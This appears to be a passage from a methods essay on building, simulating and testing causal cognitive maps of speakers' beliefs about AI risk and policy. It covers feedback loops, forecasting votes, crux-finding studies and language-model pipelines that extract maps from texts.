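The choice of formula can change the answer. Suppose Speaker A thinks licensing would strongly slow competition (−3) and push some work to secretive developers (+2). Speaker A also thinks that competition and secretive development each shorten testing slightly (−1), and that the two remaining links on each path are strong (−3 and +3). The formula of Septer and colleagues gives −1 for the path through competition and +0.67 for the path through secretive developers, so on average licensing slightly lowers the chance of catastrophe.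 The weakest-link method gives −1 and +1, which leaves the conflict between the paths unresolved. Neither result can be called right unless Speaker A has a view about how influences combine, and few speakers express one.

Septer and colleagues checked their formula against the employees' attitudes to the merger. For each person, they averaged the total effects on four goals, weighting the goals equally, and this average had a correlation of 0.57 with the person's attitude. This is reasonably good evidence that the calculation measures something real, although it accounts for only about a third of the variation in attitudes. However, the employees answered both sets of questions in the same survey, a year after the merger, so the attitude may have produced the map if resentment of the merger led someone to rate every link pessimistically.

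The same study offers a way to find cruxes in a group. For each link, the researchers replaced everyone's rating with the group's average and recalculated how much the overall results still varied between people. Agreement on how the merger affected employees' responsibility would have reduced the variance most, from 0.277 to 0.117. People also disagreed most about this link. Agreement on the link from new tasks to collaboration would have reduced the variance second most, because that link belongs to several paths, even though it ranked only seventh by amount of disagreement. People disagreed much more about whether the merger directly affected job satisfaction, yet agreement on that would have left the variance at 0.255.

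For a debate about AI, this means the claim people argue over most fiercely may not be the one that divides them on policy. However, the reductions are only calculated, since nobody brought the employees together to discuss responsibility and then measured their attitudes again.

### Running a map as a simulation

A fuzzy cognitive map gives every concept a value as well as giving every link a strength, and the values change step by step. Osoba and Kosko (2019), in *Beyond DAGs*, recommend such maps for exploring policy scenarios, partly because they can include feedback loops. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, can't.) At each step the computer applies one rule to every concept:

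next value = f(sum over its causes of link strength × the cause's current value)

The function f compresses the sum into a fixed range. IEEE's *Fuzzy cognitive maps* describes how the analyst sets one or more starting values and runs the simulation until the map reaches an equilibrium.

As an example, we can give the links in Speaker A's map invented strengths. Here f is the hyperbolic tangent, which keeps values between −1 and 1, and a value of 0 means no change from today. Licensing stays fixed at 1. It affects competition with a strength of −0.8 and secretive work with a strength of +0.3. Competition and secretive work each affect testing with a strength of −0.7. Testing affects undetected misalignment with a strength of −0.8, and undetected misalignment affects catastrophe with a strength of +0.9.

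| Step | Competition | Secretive work | Testing | Undetected misalignment | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.66 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.66 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.66 | 0.29 | 0.26 | −0.20 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.66 | 0.29 | 0.26 | −0.20 | −0.18 |

At step 2, for example, the sum for testing is (−0.7 × −0.66) + (−0.7 × 0.29) = 0.26, and f barely changes a number that small. The values stop changing after step 4, and licensing has lowered the chance of catastrophe.

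Now suppose that licensing slows competition only a little (−0.3) and drives a lot of work into secrecy (+0.8). With every other strength unchanged, catastrophe ends at +0.18. Speaker A gave only the direction of each effect, so both sets of strengths fit what Speaker A said. Whoever chose the strengths therefore determined whether licensing looked like a good idea.

The size of the result is no more trustworthy than its sign. If f is twice as steep, so that it takes the hyperbolic tangent of double the sum, the original strengths give −0.83 for catastrophe instead of −0.18. The difference comes entirely from a technical setting that a reader of the final chart may never see. An analyst who simulates a map should therefore try many combinations of strengths that fit the text and report how often each outcome occurs. If licensing lowers catastrophe in half of them and raises it in the other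 half, the text doesn't determine the effect of licensing.

Pooling experts' maps can hide the most important disagreement. Osoba and Kosko suggest combining such maps by weighting and adding them, and IEEE mentions averaging and voting. The two officials, for example, disagree about whether slower releases mean fewer accidents or more. If one gives the link from pace of releases to accidents a strength of +0.8 and the other gives it −0.8, the average is 0, and the pooled map implies that pace has no effect on accidents, which neither official believes. IEEE notes that disagreements between experts' maps can reveal which relationships need more investigation, but the analyst has to look for them before averaging.

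### Centrality and complexity

Some measures depend on how the concepts are linked but not on the signs of the links. The simplest form of centrality is the number of links that touch a concept. In Speaker A's map, safety testing has three links, the general interest has one, and the other five concepts have two each.

Testing's high centrality does not show that it is what Speaker A cares about most. Every path from licensing to catastrophe also runs through undetected misalignment, which has only two links, and Speaker A's argument would fail just as completely without it. Centrality also depends on how finely the coder divides the concepts. If the coder splits secretive developers into "foreign developers" and "underground developers", testing gains a fourth link although the speaker has said nothing more about it. In maps like that of Rutte's speech, where the utility concept has by far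 the most links, a high centrality score mainly shows that the speaker made many judgements.

Measures of a whole map are even harder to interpret, because they can rank the same maps differently. Speaker A's map has seven concepts and seven links, while Speaker B's has three of each. A's map is more complex if we count links, but B's is more tightly connected if we measure density, the share of possible links that are present (3 out of 6 for B, 7 out of 42 for A). Both maps have one link per concept.

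Haque, Mahmoudi and colleagues found the same trouble in real data in *Mental models, cognitive maps, and the challenge of quantitative analysis* (2023). They applied several common methods, some from network theory, to maps by 30 graduate students who had analysed a complex social and environmental problem. The methods gave inconsistent results and often failed to capture how the students' thinking differed. A researcher could therefore find a difference between almost any two camps on AI risk by trying several measures and publishing the one that separates them.

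Nadkarni and Narayanan obtained more encouraging results when they tested complexity and centrality on maps from students' texts. Complexity was related to knowledge of the subject, and centrality to general cognitive ability. Both measures predicted how well the students performed, whereas cognitive ability itself did not. They used "centrality" to mean how hierarchical the whole map is, not how many links one concept has. *Semantic Networks Extracted from Students’ Think-Aloud Data* (2025) also reports that students whose networks had more links tended to do better on a later test, though these links stood for relations of any sort, not only causes.

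The two sets of findings are compatible, since a measure can predict students' performance and still rank maps by complexity differently from other measures. But students writing about course material have good reason to show all they know, while a minister or an AI executive may leave out most of what they know to keep a speech short. Complexity in a public document on AI risk shouldn't count as a measure of expertise until someone has tested it on such documents.

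### The missing feedback loops

A feedback loop is a path that returns to the concept it started from. A loop with an even number of minus signs, including zero, reinforces a change in any of its concepts, while a loop with an odd number counteracts it. Speaker B's map contains a reinforcing loop, in which rivalry between states speeds capability work and capability work intensifies the rivalry.

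In a passage quoted in Kim's *Systems Thinking in the Management of Korean Economic Crisis*, Axelrod reports finding no loops, of any sign or length, in three maps of what decision makers had said to one another in meetings. Axelrod found this curious, because feedback is a vital part of almost any social environment, and suggested that people see causation as "flowing outwards, and not turning back". Researchers often repeat the finding as a claim that the policy makers in Axelrod's book hardly ever thought in loops, which understates the result for those three maps and extends it to the rest of the book.

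Later maps of leaders do contain loops. Kim reports that Zeev Maoz found many in a map of Henry Kissinger's beliefs. In one, fear of nuclear war makes relations with the Soviet Union more constructive, which raises hopes for peace. Those hopes soften the conflict of ideologies, which reduces the fear. But Maoz adds that Kissinger never made this whole argument. He stated each link separately, and the loop appeared only when the links were combined in the map.

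Kim mapped about 1,000 pages of statements that the South Korean president, Kim Dae-jung, made in 1998 after the financial crisis, and found loops throughout the maps. Kim and Rai's *Cognitive Maps of Policy Makers on Financial Crises* (2001) found many loops in maps of the same president and of the Malaysian prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad. These counts are weak evidence of how common loops are, because Kim's maps of the president included only the concepts that formed loops, and Kim and Rai also concentrated on links that did so. Axelrod's finding therefore holds for those three maps, but nobody has shown that it holds for leaders in general.

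The three maps might lack loops because people find loops hard to think about, because speakers leave them out when they argue for a policy, or because coding removes them.

Experiments provide good evidence that people find loops hard. Kastens and Shipley (2023), in *How does the Human Mind Think and Learn about Feedback Loops?*, point out that most people can hold only three to five items in working memory, and that even the smallest loop has four, two concepts and two links. They also describe experiments by the psychologist Barbara Tversky's team in which students read about a daily cycle of waking up, going to work, coming home and going to sleep, then drew a diagram of it. Only 20% drew anything that returned to the beginning. With the strongest hint the researchers tried, more than 40% still drew a straight line. The students were diagramming a sequence in time, not causes, and the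 improvement with hints suggests that habit is part of the explanation. Still, Kissinger's map fits the pattern of someone who states every link without closing the loop.

The ten employees whom Septer and colleagues interviewed also mentioned hardly any loops. One drew arrows both ways between job satisfaction and the quality of work, but when the interviewer asked whether this was a spiral, the employee said no, the effect ran mainly from satisfaction to quality.

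The evidence about advocacy is weaker. Kim argues that speeches usually promote a measure rather than explain how a system works, which could leave loops out. Yet the president was trying to win support for painful reforms throughout 1998, and his statements were full of loops. Kim also examined the former deputy prime minister, Kyung-Sik Kang, who had to answer for the crisis at parliamentary hearings. Kang's map had almost no loops. Kim doesn't accept self-defence as the reason, because a crisis that feeds on itself is hard to control, and pointing to such a loop would have helped Kang's case. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, since a witness who described a vicious circle would invite the question of why nobody broke it early.

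The amount of text may matter more than its purpose. Kim and Rai suspect that a map of any single speech by their two leaders might have had no loops. A thousand pages give the links many more chances to form loops. Some of the additional loops may be ones that the president believed in but never had time to spell out in a speech. Others may be errors, since more text also gives the coder more chances to join a remark from February to an unrelated one from December. Kim and Rai also suggest that leaders with a broad remit see more loops than officials who manage one area. Kim's other paper rejects this for the Korean case, since Kang had been in full charge of economic policy.

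Coding can remove loops. A loop closes only if the coder gives its first and last concepts the same label. If the coder of Speaker B's statement had written "rivalry between states" at one end and "international tension" at the other, the loop would have become a chain. Some methods forbid loops. Septer and colleagues offered their 94 employees a set of links that couldn't form a loop, because their formulas don't work on maps that contain one. i2Insights' *Seven methods for mapping systems* notes that Bayesian belief networks, which attach probabilities to a causal diagram, don't allow feedback either. But Axelrod was looking for loops, so the format of those three maps must have permitted them. Narrow labels could still have kept some loops from closing, and only recoding the same minutes with broader labels would show whether they did.

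On this evidence, the best-supported explanation for why speakers don't state loops is the limits of their thinking. The length of the material and the coder's choices largely explain why some maps have many more loops than others.

### Why loops matter for arguments about AI

Two of the most important arguments about AI risk describe feedback loops. In a race, each developer speeds up because the others do, which gives the others a reason to go faster still. In self-accelerating research, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help even more. If the coder leaves out the arrow that closes the loop, the map shows the race as a one-time speed-up and self-accelerating research as a one-time gain in productivity. Both look much less alarming, and a reader of the map would struggle to understand why the speaker is worried.

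The sign of a single link can determine whether a loop makes things worse or stabilises them. President Kim and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) agreed that the financial crisis pushed interest rates up, and that more competitive industries would export more, rebuild the country's currency reserves and so ease the crisis. But the president thought high rates made industry less competitive, so the crisis would feed itself, while IMF officials thought high rates made industry more competitive by driving out weak firms, so the crisis would help to correct itself. An argument about self-accelerating AI research can also depend on one link. The loop reinforces itself if better AI systems make the next improvement easier to find, but a second loop works against it if those systems use up the easy discoveries and leave only hard ones.

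Two people may also each believe in a different half of the same causal loop. Kim and Rai found that President Kim thought a country's low credibility attracted currency speculators, whereas Mahathir thought speculators destroyed its credibility. President Kim reformed banks and businesses, and Mahathir restricted trade in the Malaysian currency. Kim and Rai ask whether credibility and speculation might depend on each other, in which case each leader was partly right. Similarly, one speaker may say that rivalry between states drives AI development and another that AI development drives the rivalry. Their maps seem to disagree about which came first, but both speakers might accept the whole loop if they saw it.

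Even a correctly coded loop doesn't show how fast things will change. Suppose both links in Speaker B's loop have a strength of 0.8, and both concepts start slightly above today's level, at 0.1. With the steeper version of f, their values rise to 0.16, 0.25 and 0.38 over three steps and eventually settle near 0.89. If the signs stay the same but the strengths are 0.4, the values fall to 0.08, 0.06 and 0.05 and continue towards zero. The levelling off at 0.89 shouldn't be read as a forecast that the race will slow down, because f prevents any value from passing 1.

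Speakers may not have worked out what their own loop implies. Kastens and Shipley quote the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who said early in the Covid-19 pandemic that people, Kahneman included, couldn't think straight about exponential growth. Kahneman knew that epidemics grow exponentially and that France had 100 cases, but was still about to fly there. Kim and Kim, in *Cognitive Biases in Perceiving Feedback Loop Dominance*, likewise report questionnaire evidence that people misjudge when one loop takes over from another. So a speaker can accept every link in the argument for self-accelerating research and still expect slow, steady progress.

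At the end of every long path, coders of AI-risk texts should therefore check whether the speaker claims anywhere that the last concept affects an earlier one, closing a loop. If so, they should mark whether the speaker stated the loop in one passage or the coder assembled it from several. If the speaker is available, an interviewer can ask whether the effect feeds back and, if so, whether it grows or shrinks with each round.

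## Testing maps against later decisions

Tracing the paths in a map shows an analyst which policies the speaker's claims support, but the speaker may not back them. One of the original aims of Axelrod's group was to forecast such choices. The best-known studies instead compare maps with experts' explanations, simulated reactions or policies already in force. They do not use a map drawn in advance to forecast a series of later decisions.

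### What a predictive test requires

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether causal maps can forecast how legislators will vote on a bill to license AI developers. The researcher should finish the maps before the vote and leave out any text about the bill. A speech explaining a vote contains the speaker's reasons for it, so a map of that speech would match the vote even if the speaker had decided first and found the reasons afterwards. It also helps to give someone else a copy of the finished maps, because a coder who knows the result can resolve every doubtful link to match it.

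The researcher also needs a written rule for turning a map into a forecast. Axelrod's consistency rule is an obvious candidate, but it yields no forecast for a map like Speaker A's, which has conflicting paths from licensing. If the researcher drops such maps without saying so, the accuracy figure will cover only the easy cases. It is better to report both the share of maps that yielded a forecast and the share of those forecasts that came true.

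Alexander George proposed a similar test for operational codes. *When Do States Adopt Realist or Liberal Foreign Policies Toward Ongoing Wars?* (Mowle, 1996) describes how the researcher establishes a leader's beliefs, works out what behaviour should follow from them, and compares this with what the leader did. Mowle warns that beliefs may contain too many qualifications for a clear forecast. Even a match means little if the same beliefs would have fitted other behaviour equally well, or if someone with quite different beliefs would have acted the same way.

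Comparing a map-based forecast with a simpler one shows whether the map adds anything. For legislators, the obvious simple forecast is that everyone votes with their party. If that is right for 180 legislators out of 200, a map-based forecast that is right for 170 is less accurate than party membership alone, even though it is right 85% of the time. The legislators to check are those for whom the two forecasts differ. Suppose instead that there are 12 of these, and the maps are right about ten. Guessing would get at least ten right only about 2% of the time, so the maps probably contain something that party membership doesn't.

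A single famous decision can't provide this kind of evidence, because a guess at a yes-or-no choice is right half the time. Forty legislators also don't count as 40 separate cases if they all follow the same leader's instructions.

In 1998, Young and Schafer reviewed research on leaders' thinking and judged it on its theory, its method, and how well its forecasts matched observed behaviour. They applied these standards to cognitive mapping, operational code analysis, work on conceptual complexity, and image theory, which studies how leaders picture other countries.

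### The Eastern Committee in 1918

The British committee in Axelrod's volume had to settle policy towards Persia, now Iran. Axelrod used transcripts of the committee's meetings to map what its members said. According to Klein (1982), in *Decision-Making and Research Gaming*, Axelrod was surprised by how many causal claims the members made and amazed that a decision maker could use so many.

In the minutes of the War Cabinet's Eastern Committee, Lord Curzon asks the diplomat Sir Charles Marling what would happen if Britain gave up its military position in the north-west of the country. Marling expects chaos and "more or less peaceful anarchy", but no serious disturbances. A coder could draw a plus from withdrawal to chaos and a 0 from withdrawal to serious disturbances. The coder still wouldn't know whether Marling thought withdrawal would harm Britain, which depends on how much a peaceful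 sort of chaos matters. Marling's map contains these links only because Curzon asked the question.

Axelrod could use the consistency rule to check whether members backed the options their own claims supported. A good fit would show that they argued coherently, but it would be weak evidence that anyone could have forecast their choices, because the claims and the choices come from the same deliberations. A member who had already decided in favor of keeping troops in Persia would mostly mention the benefits.

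Axelrod also suspected that people simplify their beliefs to make deciding easier. As Klein describes the hypothesis, a person who sees one positive and one negative path from an option to a goal may drop links until the remaining paths agree. The simplified map guides the choice if people drop the links before choosing, but only justifies it if they drop them afterwards. Researchers can't tell which happened from minutes of the final discussion.

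Axelrod later compared the committee's arguments with those in the first talks between Hitler and Neville Chamberlain in 1938 and in a Japanese council's discussion of American military access in 1970. According to Mowle's summary, Axelrod had expected the participants to defend their own claims with evidence and attack other people's. Instead, they put forward many different arguments and did not attack one another's, even in the talks with Hitler, where the disagreements went unspoken. Axelrod concluded that a persuasive argument is often one that nobody else had thought of.

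This finding limits what we can forecast from any map drawn before a meeting. If one member raises a point that is new to the others and it decides the matter, that point will be missing from most of their maps. Votes on a bill may be easier to forecast, since legislators have usually heard the main arguments by the time they vote.

### Syria in 1970 and the war of October 1973

In September 1970, during a civil war between the Jordanian government and Palestinian forces, Syria sent tanks into northern Jordan. The tanks withdrew after three days of fighting the Jordanian army, according to *U.S. Joint Military Contributions to Countering Syria's 1970 Invasion of Jordan* (Mobley, 2009).

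Matthew Bonham and Michael Shapiro studied the intervention in "Explanation of the Unexpected", a chapter of Axelrod's volume. They used a map of expert beliefs from before the crisis to work out how an expert would explain a hypothetical event of this kind. After the real intervention, they compared this explanation with maps of how experts explained what had happened, and the two were strikingly similar.

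This study predicted only how experts would explain the intervention, though Kim and Rai cite it as a successful prediction of the intervention itself. The researchers started from the event and derived reasons for it. To forecast the intervention, they would have needed to map the beliefs of Syria's leaders and show that invading Jordan followed from them.

Predicting how someone will explain an event can still be useful. After a serious AI accident, a regulator who blames competition between labs will probably want different laws from one who blames rivalry between states. If researchers could forecast each regulator's explanation from older maps, they would also learn something about the laws that might follow.

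But we can't judge the similarity between the Syrian maps without a rival forecast. Mobley notes that American leaders saw the intervention in terms of the Cold War and prepared to block the Soviet Union from acting on Syria's behalf. If the experts thought along the same lines, someone without a map could have forecast that they would mention the Soviet Union.

Bonham, Shapiro and Trumble (1979) then asked whether a war changes people's maps. They interviewed a sample of American foreign policy officials about the Arab-Israeli conflict in 1971–72 and again in 1974–75, before and after Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973. The researchers used both sets of maps to simulate the officials' reactions to the war, and the comparison showed almost no restructuring of beliefs. The war reinforced some officials' views, while others came to see certain concepts as having a negative effect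 on their values instead of a positive one.

This stability helps researchers who want to fix a map before an event and use it afterwards. But an official's policy can reverse when one arrow changes sign, even if the map keeps all the same concepts and arrows. Researchers who map people again after an AI incident should therefore count sign changes separately from added or removed concepts and arrows.

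The comparison was also between two simulated reactions. A stronger test would compare the simulation based on the 1971–72 maps with what each official recommended during the war.

### Army officers in a war game

A war game makes such a test easier, because several people face the same situation and the researcher sees every move. Klein's thesis describes one in which seven army officers each commanded forces in two scenarios, a defence and an advance. Klein coded the orders and reports each officer issued at the start, which produced 14 maps.

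Klein traced every path from an action or an outside event to one of the officer's goals and calculated the share of paths that helped the goal. In one map, five of the seven paths did, a score of 0.71. The experimenters also judged how confident each officer was and measured how much of each text described the present situation instead of speculating about the future. Confident officers tended to score high on both measures. The agreement between the three rankings was statistically significant in the defence and narrowly missed significance in the advance.

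These results connect the maps to something outside them, though it is confidence rather than a decision. The experimenters had also noticed the differences in confidence while reading the texts they used for the maps, so optimistic wording could have raised both the confidence rating and the map score.

Klein tracked how the maps changed during the game, and one officer's maps show why forecasting the moves would have been hard. At the start of the defence, this officer planned to hold two task forces where they were. In the second round, the officer's map included a new action, moving one of them to higher ground. No rule could have derived that move from the first map, which didn't contain it.

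Maps should therefore do better at predicting decisions with a short, known list of options, such as a vote on a bill. They should do worse at predicting how an AI company will respond when a competitor releases a stronger model, unless the researcher can list the likely responses beforehand and ask the company's head about each one.

### Explaining a policy after the fact

Kim and Rai use feedback loops to explain why, after the 1997 financial crisis, President Kim chose reform and Mahathir chose currency controls. They argue that self-correcting loops dominated President Kim's map, so he expected the economy to recover and adopted reforms to speed up the recovery. They found mainly loops that made things worse in Mahathir's map, and he could see no way out except to break one.

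The argument is plausible, but it isn't a forecast. The South Korean president's map comes entirely from speeches made after the main decision, because South Korea accepted the IMF's programme in December 1997 and the speeches in the study date from February to December 1998. Mahathir's map comes partly from such speeches, because his run from June 1997 to December 1998 and Malaysia introduced its currency controls in September 1998.

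The same maps could also have explained different policies, because an analyst who already knows what a leader did can usually find a loop to match. Mahathir's map includes a virtuous circle of good relations between countries, which an analyst could have cited as the reason if Malaysia had kept its currency market open. In Kim's separate study of President Kim's speeches, high interest rates create a self-reinforcing loop that worsens the crisis, the opposite of the self-correcting loop that Kim and Rai emphasise.

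Kim and Rai themselves recommend using maps to understand leaders rather than to predict what they will do. They point out that circumstances also shape decisions, that there is a long gap between thinking and acting, and that leaders' public statements may not be credible.

Selective reading causes a similar problem even when no map is used. Mowle observes that some of Neville Chamberlain's remarks about the Munich crisis of 1938 sound like realism, the view that states mainly look after their own power and security, while others sound like liberalism, which puts more faith in cooperation. A historian could defend either label by quoting selectively.

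To avoid this, Mowle scored official statements systematically. The dissertation covers statements by the American, Canadian and Indian governments about 36 foreign wars between 1978 and 1994. Each statement received five scores for liberalism and five for realism, each from 0 to 2, and Mowle combined the totals in one measure:

worldview = ln((total liberal score + 1) / (total realist score + 1))

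A statement with equal totals scores 0. One with seven liberal points and no realist points scores 2.08, and the reverse scores −2.08.

Leaders' statements seemed to match their states' actions. States whose leaders made liberal statements tended to act with other states, and those whose leaders made realist statements tended to act alone. States may also have been somewhat more likely to intervene when their leaders' statements were more liberal. India did not fit the general pattern of when governments adopt each view. The final analysis covered only the United States and Canada.

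This is the largest comparison of statements with behaviour among these studies, but some of the match may result from the coding and timing of the statements. Mowle's discussion of the coding suggests that praise for a multilateral approach counts as liberal. A government that has just joined a coalition will probably praise multilateral action, so its statement may reflect a decision already made rather than a belief that led to it. All the statements concern wars already under way, so it is hard to tell whether the belief or the decision came first.

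Mowle's test also provides little evidence about causal maps, because it doesn't use them. Mowle considered using Young's WorldView program, which can calculate how many changes would turn one map into another, but decided against it because coding whole texts would have taken too long and the resulting distances would have been hard to interpret. For example, "N is an ally" is only one step from "N is a victim", but further from a statement that N has helped us before and would do so again, which means nearly the same thing. Researchers who measure the distance between two people's maps of AI risk face the same difficulty. The distance may be small even if the two people completely disagree about the sign of one causal link, and it may be large because they use different wording.

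### What happens when people discuss their cruxes

If a map correctly identifies a crux, evidence about the crux should change the person's conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute has come closest to testing this for AI risk, although it used probability estimates instead of maps.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report on a tournament in which specialists and generalists with strong forecasting records estimated the risk from various threats to humanity. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run. Participants had four months to discuss their reasons and had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group materially changed the other's views.

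In a follow-up, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The concerned group, all experts in the field, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly forecasters with outstanding records, put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds most.

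A question is a crux for someone if its possible answers would lead them to different estimates. Suppose a concerned participant sees a 25% chance that AI systems will evade human control in some specified way by 2030. If that happens, their estimate of the chance of catastrophe would rise from 20% to 32%, and if it doesn't, the estimate would fall to 16%. These numbers are consistent, since 0.25 × 32 + 0.75 × 16 = 20. The expected size of the change is 0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 4 = 6 percentage points, so this would be a strong crux. A question whose answer would move the estimate by half a point either way would be a weak one.

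The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that neither group moved substantially towards the other. The participants found only weak cruxes, and expected one of the best questions to close about one percentage point of the roughly 20-point gap between the groups.

One reason may be that the disagreement rests on many claims at once. If ten links each accounted for a tenth of the disagreement, settling one would leave most of it. Another possible reason is that the important claims concern events long after 2030. A map could help distinguish these explanations by showing how many links two people disagree about and which of those links early evidence could affect.

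Percentage points also hide changes among sceptics. A sceptic who tripled an estimate of 0.12% would have changed their mind considerably but moved by only about a quarter of a point. Studies of this kind should report relative changes as well.

People may also change their minds in ways that neither a probability nor a signed link records. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with opponents on a shared study. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and about 41% said it was complicated. One scholar in the last group explained that the studies had shown when each side's intuition held. On a map, this would add a condition to a link without changing its sign. Someone might also accept that licensing increases secret development in countries with weak inspectors and still think that it reduces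 accidents at home. A researcher who looked only for reversed signs would miss these changes and conclude that the discussion had achieved nothing.

### Tests for maps of AI-risk beliefs

Bills offer some of the best tests because they have fixed texts, public votes and few options. The researcher would map legislators' beliefs from statements they made before the bill appeared. Someone who had not seen the maps would then list what the bill does, such as requiring licences or compelling companies to report near misses. This would prevent the researcher from deciding what counts as "licensing" after seeing which reading gave the better forecast.

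Amendments are especially useful for testing maps because the maps may correctly predict a switch that a simpler forecast could miss. Suppose the two invented officials are legislators, and the bill begins as a licensing law. The maps predict that the first will support it and the second will oppose it. If a committee then replaces licensing with compulsory reporting of near misses, the maps predict that the second official will switch to supporting the bill, because both officials think reporting reduces accidents. A forecast based on party membership would predict no switch unless the party had also changed its position.

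Legislators sometimes vote against their own beliefs, perhaps to help a local employer. To tell such votes apart from errors in the map, the researcher can ask legislators confidentially, before the vote, whether they think the bill would do good. If a legislator's answer matches the forecast from the map but the vote does not, the map may be accurate and the legislator may have voted for other reasons. If neither matches, the error is more likely in the map or the forecasting rule.

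Signatures on public statements are easier to collect but harder to interpret. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. If a person's map has a path from advanced AI to extinction, that is enough to forecast support for the statement, but forecasting support for the letter also requires a link from a pause to lower risk. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the statement but not the letter. This would fit maps that lack the link, but it would also fit the simpler forecast that company heads don't sign letters asking them to pause their main work.

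A missing signature is ambiguous too, because the person may have refused or may never have seen the text. Researchers can avoid this problem by sending the same few statements to everyone whose beliefs they have mapped and asking for a yes or no to each. The statements should differ by one claim at a time, so that each answer tests a particular link. Even then, signing requires little commitment. Elon Musk signed the letter calling for a pause and launched a new AI company the same year.

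The most direct way to test a crux is to show people evidence about it and see how their views change. The two officials disagree only about whether slower releases lead to fewer accidents or more. A researcher could first ask them what finding would change their minds, and by how much. The researcher would then recruit a larger group of people who disagree in the same way and randomly assign half of them to read a study of what careless companies did when careful ones slowed down. The other half would read an equally long study of something unrelated. If the maps are right, the relevant study should shift its readers' views on licensing in the direction of its findings but leave their views on near-miss reporting unchanged. If both views shift, the readers may have become more or less favourable to regulation in general.

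The alternative to a map's predictions is the forecast that nobody changes their mind. Judging by the four-month tournament, that forecast is hard to beat. A fair test therefore needs evidence that the participants said beforehand would change their minds.

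## Extracting causal maps with language models

Testing maps against the votes of 200 legislators would take 200 maps, and coders produced only 58 by hand from the euro-crisis speeches. Researchers have therefore built pipelines, fixed sequences of instructions for a language model to turn a document into a map. Causal Map's pipeline finds the causal claims first and then settles on concepts, while the pipeline from Bart Kosko and colleagues starts with chosen concepts and then looks for links between them.

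### Claims first

Causal Map's software divides a text into short pieces and tells a language model to list every causal claim in each, with a cause, an effect and a word-for-word quotation. The model can then review its list to add, correct or delete links. The software drops any link whose quotation it can't find in the text. The cause and effect labels are grouped only after this check, for instance with the magnets that Causal Map used for central bank speeches.

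The search catches invented quotations, but not real ones that don't support the link. Causal Map's *Evaluating AI-assisted causal coding* describes a set of instructions that got 52% of the links wrong, even though the maps seemed better because they had longer causal chains and fewer isolated pieces. Many links rested on real fragments of text that didn't support them. Later instructions required quotations of at least two sentences that contained the cause, the effect and the connection between them. Anyone who maps arguments about AI risk will be pleased to see long chains, so they could easily overlook wrong links too.

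In the main test of this pipeline, the researchers told the model to ignore hypothetical claims. In Speaker A's statement, that instruction could remove everything about what licensing "would" do, leaving the policy off the map. A project on AI risk should tell the model to include hypothetical claims and label them.

### Concepts first

Panda, Adigun and Kosko (2026), in *The Agentic Leash*, give a language model three sets of instructions, one after another:

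1. List every noun, noun phrase and pronoun, sentence by sentence, and replace each pronoun with whatever it refers to.
2. Keep only the nouns that stand for something that can increase or decrease and that have a causal connection to another such noun.
3. Pair each remaining concept with every other, look for a verb in the text that connects them, and give the link a sign and a strength between −1 and 1. Quote the text as evidence.

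Wrightson's coders looked for verbs more than nouns. Starting with nouns means all the links use one list of concepts, so they are more likely to join up into paths. But a concept that the second step removes can't come back in the third. In Speaker A's statement, the model might discard "secretive developers", because a group of companies isn't something that increases or decreases. The map would then also lose the path by which licensing does harm. A human coder avoids this by writing "work by secretive developers".

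The third step also includes many questions whose correct answer is "no link". A map with n concepts has n² − n ordered pairs, so Speaker A's seven concepts give 42 pairs and the 84 concepts in Rutte's speech give 6,972. The coder of that speech found 115 claims. If a model wrongly reported a link for only 1% of the other pairs, it would add almost 70 false links.

### Kissinger's article on ChatGPT

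In 1986, Kosko based the first published fuzzy cognitive map on a newspaper article by Henry Kissinger about peace in the Middle East. Panda and colleagues also used a Kissinger article for their main example, "ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution", which he published with Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2023.

In a first test, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, and a person each mapped the same passage about how misinformation on the internet leads AI systems to hallucinate. The model's map had five concepts and six links, while the person's had four concepts and five links. The model's additional concept was "difficulty discerning truth".

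Panda and colleagues describe the link from "lack of citations" to this concept as negative, but the evidence they quote is that ChatGPT's lack of citations "makes it difficult to discern truth from misinformation". The concept therefore increases with the lack of citations, and the link should be positive. Either the model chose the wrong sign or the paper misreports it. Readers can spot the problem quickly because the paper includes the quotation.

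Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted 15 concepts from the full article, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 extracted 20. Panda and colleagues combined the two maps into one with 24 concepts and 52 links, so 11 concepts were in both maps, four only in Gemini's and nine only in GPT-4.1's. The combined map averages the link strengths, so a link that only one model found keeps half its strength.

Panda and colleagues then ran the maps as simulations. Gemini's map settled into a four-step limit cycle, a sequence of states that repeats forever. In this cycle, people use generative AI widely, leaders at first govern ethically, misinformation spreads, and the use of AI comes and goes in waves. The article never mentions waves. Panda and colleagues say that it implies them, but the result also depends on the strengths that the model assigned to the verbs. When they added GPT-4.1's links, the map settled into a two-step cycle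 instead, in which human knowledge and human understanding alternate.

This second cycle may come from a paragraph in the article that Panda and colleagues reprint. Kissinger and co-authors write there that in Enlightenment science, understanding became knowledge through hypothesis, and "induction was knowledge turning into understanding". They say AI breaks this pattern because it "furthers human knowledge but not human understanding". If the cycle does come from the remarks on the Enlightenment, the simulation predicts for the age of AI what Kissinger and co-authors say was true before it. The map couldn't show that a claim applied only to the past.

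A coder who applied the older rules to the same paragraph would draw a plus from AI to human knowledge and a 0 from AI to human understanding. Kosko's maps would lose the 0 because they store a denied influence as a missing link.

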